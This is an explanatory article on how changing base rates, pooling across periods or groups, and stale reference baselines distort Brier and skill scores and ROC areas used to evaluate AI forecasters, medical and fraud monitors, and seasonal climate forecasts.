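# How drifting base rates undermine the evaluation of AI forecasters and monitors over time

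## Forecasts, monitors and the base rates they are scored against

An AI forecaster is a system, now usually a large language model with supporting software, that assigns probabilities to future events, such as a 30% chance that a central bank cuts interest rates in September. An AI monitor watches a stream of cases and flags the ones it classes as harmful, faulty or abnormal. It might look for fraudulent card payments, network intrusions, hospital patients developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), or users trying to misuse a chatbot. Evaluators score both kinds of system in much the same way. They collect the outputs, wait to learn what happened, and compute a score.

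Many of these scores depend on the *base rate*, the share of cases in a given population and period in which the event occurs. Base rates change over time. For example, flu is seasonal and fraud comes in waves. When the base rate changes, a score can rise or fall even though the system is as good as it was before. Meteorologists encountered this problem long before AI forecasters existed, and much of the vocabulary below comes from them.

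### What an AI forecaster does

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical product as a frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a "scaffold", a program that uses prompts and tools to lead the model through a long research process. The system takes a question with a rule for settling it, searches for and reads evidence, and returns a probability that the answer is yes. For example, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question, dated July 1, 2026, on whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The statistics office's release of August 13 settles it. Other questions in the set concern company earnings, central-bank decisions, elections and drug approvals.

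AI forecasters are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. On December 1, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). When differences are this small, a change in the events being forecast can easily affect scores more than a change in the forecaster.

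### Scoring probabilities

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for question $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score is "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it actually believes.

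*Calibration* is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other number. No single forecast can show this, so evaluators sort many forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that occurred. Wang and colleagues use ten bins and report the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each:

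$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{10} m_k\,|f_k - r_k|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of forecasts, $m_k$ is the number that fall in bin $k$, $f_k$ is their average, and $r_k$ is the share of events in that bin that happened. Lower values are better.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the individual cases can still be perfectly calibrated by answering every question with the base rate, for as long as that base rate holds. These forecasts are the same for every case, so they can't tell any two cases apart.

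That dull forecaster is useful as a yardstick, though. A raw Brier score means little on its own, since anyone can score close to zero on rain in the Sahara by forecasting none. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group under the World Meteorological Organization, therefore separates accuracy (how close the forecasts came) from skill (how much closer they came than some simple alternative). The alternative is the *reference forecast*. In meteorology it is usually the long-run frequency of the event or "persistence", the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. The *skill score* is then

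$$SS = 1 - \frac{BS}{BS_{\text{ref}}}$$

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and negative values are worse than the reference. Take five invented questions, two of which resolve "yes", so that the base rate is 0.4:

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error of a constant 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
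| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| **Mean** | | **0.062** | **0.24** |

The skill score is 1 − 0.062/0.24, or about 0.74. This comparison is slightly unfair because the reference uses a base rate that nobody knew until all five questions had resolved. Evaluators of real systems often use base rates known only in hindsight too.

Real skill scores are much lower. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models, without search, on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183, against 0.216 for a constant forecast at the base rate, which gives it a skill of 0.15. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, a skill of −0.08. If the reference is a constant forecast of 50% instead, Qwen's skill rises to +0.06, so the same forecasts look slightly useful rather than worse than useless. A stronger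 reference lowers the skill score. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best language model working alone has a Brier score of 0.095, which looks excellent beside Opus 4.1's, but its skill is about −0.25 because the reference, a calibrated forecast from outside the model, scores 0.076.

### Scoring alarms

A monitor's output is an alarm or no alarm, so there are four possible results per case. The Joint Working Group illustrates them with a made-up year of daily rain forecasts:

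| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 | 38 |
| No rain forecast | 23 | 222 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of actual events that the system caught, here 82 of 105 rainy days, or 0.78. Doctors call it sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-events that set off an alarm, here 38 of 260 dry days, or 0.15. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. *Precision* is the share of alarms that were correct, here 82 of 120, or 0.68. Meteorologists call one minus precision the "false alarm ratio" and the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate", which are easy to confuse.

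The true-positive rate is calculated only over events and the false-positive rate only over non-events. Precision is calculated over all flagged cases, which can include both, so it depends on how common the event is.

Most monitors compute a numerical score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more events but also produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The *area under the ROC curve* is the chance that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The area doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked.

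The same sepsis monitor can score well on ROC area and poorly on precision. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The ROC area ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, but precision was only 0.13 to 0.26 when each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest ROC area but a precision of 0.20, partly because only about 2% of its patients developed sepsis.

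Those figures count each hospital encounter as one case. Precision at MetroHealth fell to 0.02 when each score counted as a case and the outcome was sepsis within the next four hours. A base rate depends on the unit and time window as well as the population, so changing the unit in a comparison also changes the base rate.

Monitors are also hard to evaluate because the true labels can arrive late or never. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that banks take weeks to confirm a fraudulent chargeback, and that a lender learns whether applicants would repay only for those it accepted. An evaluator may therefore not know the current base rate when trying to correct for it.

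### Three ways the world can change

A process is *stationary* if its statistical properties stay the same over time, though monthly counts still vary by chance. If the event rate is 5% and a month has 200 cases, the expected number of events is 10, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable. In a *non-stationary* process, the 5% rate itself can change. When events are rare, it can take a lot of data to tell a changed rate from chance variation.

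Write $x$ for the features that a system sees and $y$ for the outcome. Researchers distinguish three kinds of change.

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but more patients have it. This is *label shift*, sometimes called prior probability shift, in which the base rate $P(y)$ changes while $P(x|y)$, the appearance of sick and of healthy patients, does not.

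**The mix of cases changes.** In *covariate shift*, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y|x)$, the risk for a patient with given features, stays the same. When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals cancelled elective surgery and the patients who remained were sicker on average. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first case with the three weeks after. The share of patients setting off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan turned its alerts off. This is an imperfect example of covariate shift because the study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, and a new disease may well have changed what the features meant. Clean examples are rare enough that *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) has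 a separate term, "pure covariate drift", for cases where $P(y|x)$ stays the same.

**Concept drift** is a change in the relation between features and outcome. In an example from *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a hospital changes its procedures, and patients who arrive in the same condition as last year's patients now have different outcomes. A model trained on last year's records has learned a relation that no longer holds.

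The categories overlap more than the tidy definitions suggest. A sicker mix of patients usually means more sepsis, so covariate shift tends to move the base rate as well. And label shift changes $P(y|x)$, as Bayes' theorem shows:

$$\frac{P(y=1|x)}{P(y=0|x)} = \frac{P(x|y=1)}{P(x|y=0)}\times\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}$$

Suppose a cough is ten times as common among pneumonia patients as among everyone else. At a base rate of 0.1%, a coughing patient has about a 1% chance of pneumonia. At 5%, the chance is about 34%, even though coughs are still ten times as common among pneumonia patients. The change in base rate has changed $P(y|x)$, here the probability of pneumonia given a cough. The term "concept drift" is most useful for changes in $P(y|x)$ that a new base rate or a new mix of cases cannot explain.

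### Live tests and backtests

One way to evaluate a forecaster is a *live test*, in which the system answers questions about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, is a live test. The outcomes cannot leak because they do not exist yet, but results take weeks or months, and the evaluator can use only the questions open at the time. Systems tested at different times therefore answer different questions, which is why Wang and colleagues hold that live scores from different periods are not comparable.

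In a *backtest* (climate scientists say "hindcast"), the system forecasts past events as if their outcomes were not yet known. The evaluator picks a past forecast date, lets the system see only what was public before it, and can score the answers immediately. A question is fair if its answer had not been published by the forecast date, even if the period it asks about was over. In the UK growth question, the quarter had ended by July 1, but the estimate was not yet out.

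Even when its search results are restricted, a language model may remember the answer if the event came before its *training cutoff*, the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contain nothing. Backtests should therefore use forecast dates after the cutoff, which is hard to do in practice. Li and colleagues counted a question as "post-cutoff" if it resolved on or after June 30, 2025, a boundary they based on the earliest cutoff among their four Claude models. Their list of cutoffs, some of which are estimates, gives July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 for the other three. So some "post-cutoff" questions resolved before those three models' cutoffs, and among the Claude figures, only the one for Opus 4.1 avoids this problem.

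### Skill and circumstance in one number

Suppose an event has a true probability $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. The expected squared error is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second depends only on the event, so skill can't reduce it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for a one-in-a-hundred accident. An evaluator wants the first term alone but can't calculate it, because the event's true probability, $q$, is unknown. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) starts from this problem. The Brier score gives only the sum of the two terms, plus random variation from the outcome.

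Luck can change a score substantially. The forecasting company Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's own forecasters over 16 races. That score assumes that Mary Peltola would win the close race in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If she lost, the same forecasts would score 0.108, about a quarter worse. The two figures imply that the forecasters had given Peltola roughly a 68% chance.

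Luck averages out over enough questions, but a change in the base rate doesn't, because it shifts the second term for a whole period at once. The skill score is meant to correct for this by dividing by the error of a reference forecast for the same events. But the reference forecast also needs a base rate, which has to be estimated from past data, and when base rates drift, those data may no longer resemble the period in which the system is used.

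## How a changing base rate alters a score without any change in skill

The formula for the expected squared error on one event also covers a whole period, if $q$ is the period's base rate and the forecaster gives every question the same probability $p$. A share $q$ of the questions resolve "yes" with an error of $(1-p)^2$ each, and the rest have an error of $p^2$ each, so the expected Brier score is

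$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

A forecaster that sets its probability $p$ to the base rate $q$ on every question has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.21 at a base rate of 30% and 0.09 at 10%. If the base rate falls from 30% to 10% and the forecaster lowers $p$ to match, its expected score drops by more than half, although it still can't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

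The same arithmetic distorts averages over mixed question sets. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. A forecaster that knows only the two rates gets a Brier score of about 0.149. Predicting every rare event perfectly improves this only to 0.125. A forecaster could get about the same score without learning anything about the rare events, by sorting the 50% questions into a 72% group and a 28% group. The paper also claims that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events. With equal numbers of questions, this is true for events rarer than about 1% but not for the 5% events in the example, because telling 40% events from 60% events lowers the Brier score by only 0.01 per question.

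### The three parts of a Brier score

Real forecasters vary their probabilities, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how to split their scores in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the $N$ forecasts by the probability stated. Group $k$ has $m_k$ forecasts of $f_k$, and a share $r_k$ of its events happened. With $\bar y$ for the base rate over all the questions, the Brier score is

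$$BS = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k m_k(f_k-r_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k m_k(r_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration error, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how far the groups' outcomes differ from the overall base rate, and higher is better. A forecaster that always states the base rate has zero resolution. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the event happened.

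Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a more intuitive reading. Replace each forecast with the share of events that happened in its group. The resulting improvement in the Brier score is the reliability term. Now replace every forecast with the overall base rate. The new score is the uncertainty term, and the amount by which it is worse than the recalibrated score is the resolution. It follows that the skill score against the period's own base rate is

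$$SS = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Siegert decomposes the Brier score for 27 years of forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the one before. With the forecasts sorted into five bins, the score of 0.139 was made up of 0.023 for reliability, minus 0.125 for resolution, plus 0.241 for uncertainty. When Siegert fitted a smooth calibration curve instead, reliability fell to 0.010 and resolution to 0.113, while uncertainty stayed at 0.241. The split between reliability and resolution therefore depends partly on the evaluator's method.

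Resolution also depends partly on the base rate. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses the law of total variance to derive resolution as the part of the outcomes' variance that the forecasts account for. Resolution therefore can't exceed the uncertainty, which is the total variance of the outcomes. As events become rarer, that variance shrinks, and so does the highest resolution a forecaster can achieve.

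### A score that halves

Suppose the base rate falls from 0.30 to 0.10 between two years, and a forecaster's Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.08. The developer could announce that the error had halved. Measured against each year's own base rate, though, skill drops:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Score of a constant forecast at the base rate | 0.21 | 0.09 |
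| Skill score | 0.24 | 0.11 |

A lower skill score doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster got worse. A forecaster could have as its only evidence a warning sign that appears before 75% of events and 25% of non-events. It knows each year's base rate and applies Bayes' theorem correctly. In the first year it states 56% when the sign is present and 12.5% when it is absent, and in the second year 25% and 3.6%. Its expected Brier scores are 0.164 and 0.080, and its skill scores are 0.22 and 0.11, almost the same as in the table. The sign is equally informative in both years, and the ROC area is 0.75 in each. The change in base rate alone improved the Brier score and lowered the skill score.

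A skill score is still a better guide than a raw Brier score, since it at least removes the advantage of easier questions. But it also depends on the base rate, so a lower skill score does not by itself show that a forecaster got worse. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, contains a case where the loss looks real. The forecasts concern whether a word appears at least once in a community's records for a year. When the forecasting model no longer matched the process behind the data, the Brier score rose from 0.067 to 0.115 and the skill score fell from 0.24 to 0.13. Resolution fell by about 15%, but this probably understates the loss, because the base rate had moved from 0.90 towards 0.50, which raised the uncertainty from 0.088 to about 0.13. A forecaster that could still separate cases as well as before would normally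 have gained resolution from that change.

None of this affects a comparison between two forecasters on the same questions, because the uncertainty term is the same for both and cancels. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same situations. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, measures an agent's edge over a prediction market as the gain in resolution plus the gain in reliability, with no uncertainty term. Li and colleagues take the difference in squared error on each question and average the differences, using only questions for which both models gave a readable probability. They don't fill in missing answers, because models fail on different questions and any default value would favor one of them.

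### Two islands with no weather forecasters

So far each period has had its own reference. Evaluators often pool several periods or places instead and compute a single skill score, which creates a different problem. The meteorologist Thomas Hamill noticed it after publishing a ROC curve for five-day wind forecasts that looked much better than experience suggested was possible. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) traced such results to pooling.

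They imagined a planet that is all ocean except for two small islands, where forecasting is impossible beyond knowing each island's usual climate. On the first island, each day's maximum temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $+\alpha$ and standard deviation 1. On the second, the mean is $-\alpha$. The event is a temperature above zero. Each day's forecast consists of 100 further random draws from the same island's distribution, unrelated to the actual temperature, and the forecast probability is the share of draws above zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days per island for each value of $\alpha$. They then pooled the islands and computed three measures:

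- the Brier skill score, with the pooled base rate as the reference
- the ROC skill score, which is twice the ROC area minus one
- the equitable threat score, a measure for yes/no forecasts that is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones, calculated here from a single random draw per day

All three scores should have been zero throughout. They were close to zero when the islands had the same climate, but they rose with $\alpha$, and at large values of $\alpha$ the forecasts scored as nearly perfect. The design implies a Brier skill score of about 0.46 at $\alpha=1$, where the event happens on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, and about 0.91 at $\alpha=2$.

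The cause is the reference. The two islands together always have a base rate of 50%, so the reference forecast is 50% everywhere, which nobody on either island would use. For equally large groups with base rates $q_k$ and an average rate $\bar q$, the pooled uncertainty is

$$\bar q(1-\bar q) = \text{average of } q_k(1-q_k) \;+\; \text{variance of the } q_k$$

If a forecaster predicts only the base rate of each group, its error equals the first term on the right. The variance between the group rates then counts as resolution, so the forecaster's pooled skill score is that variance divided by $\bar q(1-\bar q)$. Its apparent skill increases as the group rates move further apart.

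Hamill and Juras propose computing the reference error separately within each group, or "stratum". If group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ cases, and $BS_k$ and $BS_{\text{ref},k}$ are the forecaster's and the reference's Brier scores there, one version is

$$SS_A = 1 - \frac{BS}{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}BS_{\text{ref},k}}$$

The other version computes a skill score for each group and averages them:

$$SS_B = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(1-\frac{BS_k}{BS_{\text{ref},k}}\right)$$

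They average the groups' ROC areas or threat scores with the same weights they use for $SS_B$. On the two islands, all these methods give zero apart from sampling error.

The two Brier versions can disagree when skill is real but varies between groups, because $SS_A$ gives more weight to groups with more uncertainty. Slides by Hamill and Juras give an example with one dry day at each of two places. At the first place, the forecast and the local base rate are both 5%, so skill is 0. At the second, the forecast is 5% and the base rate is 25%, so skill is 0.96. The average, $SS_B$, is 0.48, but $SS_A$ is 0.92.

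Pooling also inflates scores for real weather forecasts. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States. The threat score was about 0.415 when they put all places into one table, but about 0.28 when they grouped places into six categories by how often such rain fell and averaged the six scores.

### The same effect over time

Periods can take the place of islands. Let the base rate be 0.1 in one period and 0.5 in another with the same number of questions, and let a forecaster state 10% throughout the first and 50% throughout the second:

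| | First period | Second period | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Score of a constant forecast at the base rate | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Skill score | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| ROC area | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

This forecaster cannot tell two questions from the same period apart, yet its skill of 0.19 is higher than the 0.15 that Claude Opus 4.1 scored on Polymarket questions, measured against that set's base rate.

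The ROC area rises because it compares every event with every non-event, including pairs from different periods. The second period contains five-sixths of the events but only 36% of the non-events, and every question in it gets the higher forecast. A randomly chosen event therefore tends to rank above a randomly chosen non-event. The area isn't affected by calibration, but that doesn't prevent the rise, because a forecaster can improve the ranking just by knowing the date.

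Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found the same inflation in a medical AI system, where the base rate differed between hospitals rather than between periods. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed signs of pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking images by hospital alone gave a ROC area of 0.861. A neural network trained on both sets reached 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. A second network could identify the source hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases, so the first network could have used the same information.

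Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in rates was responsible by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. A network trained with a tenfold difference in rates did better on pooled test images than one trained with equal rates, but not on images from a third hospital system in Indiana. A system trained on several years of data could similarly learn to recognize the year from product names or the format of a record.

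### A relative of Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds within every subgroup weakens, disappears or reverses when an analyst combines the subgroups. Hamill and Juras cite Simpson's 1951 paper and the statistician William Cochran, who warned in 1954 against combining tables if the event's probability might differ between them.

The forecaster whose Brier score fell from 0.16 to 0.08 had a skill score of 0.24 in the first year and 0.11 in the second. If the two years are of equal size, pooling them gives a Brier score of 0.12, a base rate of 0.20 and a reference error of 0.16. The pooled skill score is therefore 0.25, which is higher than in either year. The stratified versions give 0.20 for $SS_A$ and 0.17 for $SS_B$.

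Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) describe this behavior in hydrology in *The divide and measure nonconformity*. Hydrologists commonly rate models of river flow by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a skill score that uses the average observed flow as its reference. In one example, a model scores 0.77 on an ordinary stretch of the record, 0.75 on a flood, and 0.80 on the two together. They prove that the overall score can't be lower than the worst part's score, but it can be higher than the best part's. For one river in a dry region, the efficiency was above 0.7 over the whole test period but negative in four individual years. Much of that contrast came from the reference, because the flow barely changed in some dry years, which made those years' averages very hard to beat.

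The Brier score is an average of squared errors, so the score for two periods together always lies between the scores for each. But it can still mislead when two forecasters have answered different mixes of questions. Suppose forecaster A scores 0.07 in a quiet period and 0.20 in a busy one, while forecaster B scores 0.08 and 0.23. A is better in both. If A joined late and has 80% of its questions in the busy period, while B has 80% in the quiet one, their overall scores are 0.174 and 0.110, and B ranks first. Reweighting both records to the same mix of questions would rank A first.

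Pooling the periods can reverse how two forecasters rank by ROC area, even when both answer the same questions. Suppose a forecaster has an area of 0.65 within each period, but ignores the change in base rate and gives the same range of probabilities in both. Its pooled area is also 0.65, which is lower than the 0.74 of the forecaster in the table above, even though that forecaster can't separate any cases within a period.

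### When knowing the rate counts as skill

One can object that the pooled score is fine, because a forecaster that moves from 10% to 50% at the right time does know something, and a user who has only the long-run figure of 30% would do better by listening to it. Hamill and Juras consider this objection in their slides and accept that pooled scores are correct relative to a pooled reference, but they argue that evaluators still shouldn't use them. They say the varying base rate is a "lurking variable" that ought to be among the predictors, and that leaving it out makes real skill harder to see. If knowing the rates already brings every model close to a perfect score, good and mediocre models look alike.

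This answer is convincing for the islands, since anyone can look up an island's climate, but less so for an AI forecaster when the rate has just changed and nobody has yet counted enough events to know the new rate. Siegert's rule for choosing a reference helps in that case. Under that rule, the reference is the forecast people would issue if the system being tested were unavailable.

Suppose the base rate jumps from 10% to 50% on March 1. The fallback forecast, which relies on past frequencies, is still 10% that day and has an expected squared error of 0.41 on the new questions. A forecaster that switches to 50% at once has an expected error of 0.25, and it deserves credit for the 0.16 difference because past frequencies did not yet show the new rate. By autumn, enough questions have resolved to show that about half end in "yes". The fallback is then also close to 50%, so a forecaster deserves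 no credit for stating that rate. Scoring each question against the rate for its whole period, which is known only afterwards, would wrongly deny the forecaster credit for March, while scoring all questions against one pooled rate would wrongly give it credit for the autumn. The fairest reference is the rate that someone could have estimated on the forecast date, though it is hard to choose how much past data to use for that estimate when rates have a trend.

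A fraud team needs to predict the fraud rate to decide how many investigators to hire next month, but when it chooses which of today's payments to examine, only the ability to tell today's fraudulent payments from the legitimate ones is useful. It therefore makes sense to report the two abilities separately.

### The costs of scoring period by period

Small strata are noisy, and Hamill and Juras add that a reference rate computed from the same few outcomes it is judged on fits them too well, which makes the forecaster look worse than it is. With $n$ independent questions in a period and a true rate of $q$, the expected error of that hindsight rate is $q(1-q)(1-1/n)$. For 20 questions this is 5% below the expected error of the true rate, so a forecaster that states the true rate gets a skill score of about −0.05. If the true rate is 10%, there is also a 12% chance that none of the 20 events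 happens, which makes the reference error zero and the skill score undefined. Small reference errors affect $SS_B$ more than $SS_A$, because a single period with a tiny one can dominate the average.

Taking the reference from separate data removes that problem but not all of the bias. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two equally good forecasters whose errors are independent and normally distributed. The expected skill score of one against the other should be zero, but dividing by a noisy quantity makes it $-2/(N-2)$ for $N$ forecasts, or −0.11 for 20. Wheatcroft prefers the difference between the two scores, which is unbiased. In the halved Brier score example, the forecaster beat the reference by 0.05 in the first year and 0.01 in the second. Those differences are easier to estimate than the ratios, though their size still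 depends on the base rate.

Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores, unlike the Brier score, are generally not proper, so a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by reporting something other than its real belief. When the reference rate comes from the outcomes being scored, those outcomes affect the denominator as well as the forecaster's error. The same error then lowers the skill score more in a sample that happens to contain few events. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that the Brier skill score is proper if the reference rate comes from separate data. With a rate from the same sample, it becomes proper only as the sample grows very large. The incentive to misreport is therefore negligible over thousands of questions, but not necessarily in a stratum of 20.

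Evaluators can enlarge the strata by pooling only periods with similar base rates. Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2017), in *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall*, did this for forecasts in northern tropical Africa. For each rain gauge and calendar day, their reference used observations from that day and the two days on either side over the previous 30 years. They cited Hamill and Juras's warning but judged the window safe because neighboring days have nearly the same climate. The raw forecasts from all nine weather-forecasting systems did worse than this local reference, and statistically corrected forecasts usually did not beat it.

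Hamill and Juras also recommend a simple check before trusting any scoring method: confirm that a no-skill forecast scores zero. On an AI benchmark, an evaluator can enter each period's base rate as if it were a model's answers. If that entry gets a skill score of 0.19, pooling may also account for part of the other models' scores on the leaderboard.

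## Choosing a reference period when the base rate has a trend

Suppose an evaluator measured a base rate of 10% some years ago and still uses it as the reference forecast, although 30% of the events now happen. A forecaster that answers 30% to every question has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The old reference's expected score is higher by the square of its distance from the current rate, so it is 0.21 + 0.20² = 0.25. The forecaster therefore gets a skill score of 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16 without distinguishing between questions at all.

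A reference like this is a *stale baseline*: someone measured it in an earlier period, and it no longer describes the present. Let $q$ be the current base rate, $d$ the distance between it and the old rate, and $S$ the forecaster's skill score against the current rate. The skill score against the stale reference is then, on average,

$$SS_{\text{stale}} = 1-(1-S)\,\frac{q(1-q)}{q(1-q)+d^2}$$

In the example the fraction is 0.84. A forecaster with a skill of 0.15 against the current rate therefore appears to have 0.29. One with a skill of −0.10, which does worse than stating the current rate every time, appears to have 0.08. A stale reference inflates skill whether the rate has risen or fallen, because the formula squares the distance between the old and current rates. A fall from 30% to 10% inflates it more than the rise does, since rarer events have less unavoidable error. After such a fall,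 a forecaster that always states the new rate scores 0.31.

A stale reference doesn't change how forecasters rank on a shared set of questions, because the skill score divides all their errors by the same number. But it misleads people who want to know whether a forecaster has any skill, or who compare skill scores from different years. Suppose the base rate starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points a year, while the reference stays at 10%. A forecaster that always states the current rate scores 0.02 after one year, then 0.06, 0.11 and 0.16. It seems to improve every year, but its score rises only because the reference is further out of date.

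### Warming and the measured skill of seasonal forecasts

Climate scientists have documented this inflation in seasonal forecasts, which usually give probabilities for three categories of temperature or rainfall: below, near and above normal. Forecasters set the boundaries so that each category contains a third of the years in a past 30-year period, and the reference forecast gives each category a probability of one third. In a warming climate, far more than a third of seasons have above-normal temperatures.

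Barnston, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, checked the forecasts that the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) issued from late 1997 through 2008. The 30-year periods behind the categories ended in 1990, 1998 or 2000, depending on the date of the forecast. Over tropical land, 67.8% of seasonal temperatures were above normal. At the shortest lead time, half a month, IRI had given that category an average probability of 43.3%. The last two rows of this table follow from those two percentages:

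| Forecast of "above normal" in the tropics | Brier score | Skill against one third |
|---|---|---|
| One third every time | 0.341 | 0 |
| IRI's actual forecasts | 0.273 | 0.20 |
| 43.3% every time | 0.278 | 0.18 |
| 67.8% every time | 0.218 | 0.36 |

Someone who had issued IRI's average probability everywhere, in every season, would have had almost the same skill as IRI. So most of the 0.20 came from raising the probability of warmth across all forecasts rather than from telling warm seasons from cooler ones. IRI had some ability to tell them apart, since the ROC area for this category was 0.62. The last row is an unfair standard because nobody could have known the 67.8% in advance, but it shows how much IRI could still have gained by raising the probability of warmth further.

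The trend also distorts comparisons between variables. Barnston and colleagues report a version of the Brier skill score for several ordered categories, and a similar extension of the ROC area, on which guessing scores 0.5. Temperature forecasts outside the tropics had a skill score of 0.064 and an area of 0.522. Forecasts of tropical rainfall, which had no general trend, scored 0.011 and 0.562. The temperature forecasts look almost six times as good by skill score, although they were worse at ranking cases.

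A score that counts only whether each pick was right has the same weakness. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's (NOAA) Climate Prediction Center in the US rates its outlooks by the Heidke skill score, which compares them with randomly selected forecasts (*Skill Score Explanation*, 2003). With three categories assumed to be equally likely, a random pick is right a third of the time. Barnston and colleagues give IRI a Heidke score of 0.41 for tropical temperature, where 1 is perfect. Always picking "above normal" would have been right 67.8% of the time and scored (0.678 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or about 0.52.

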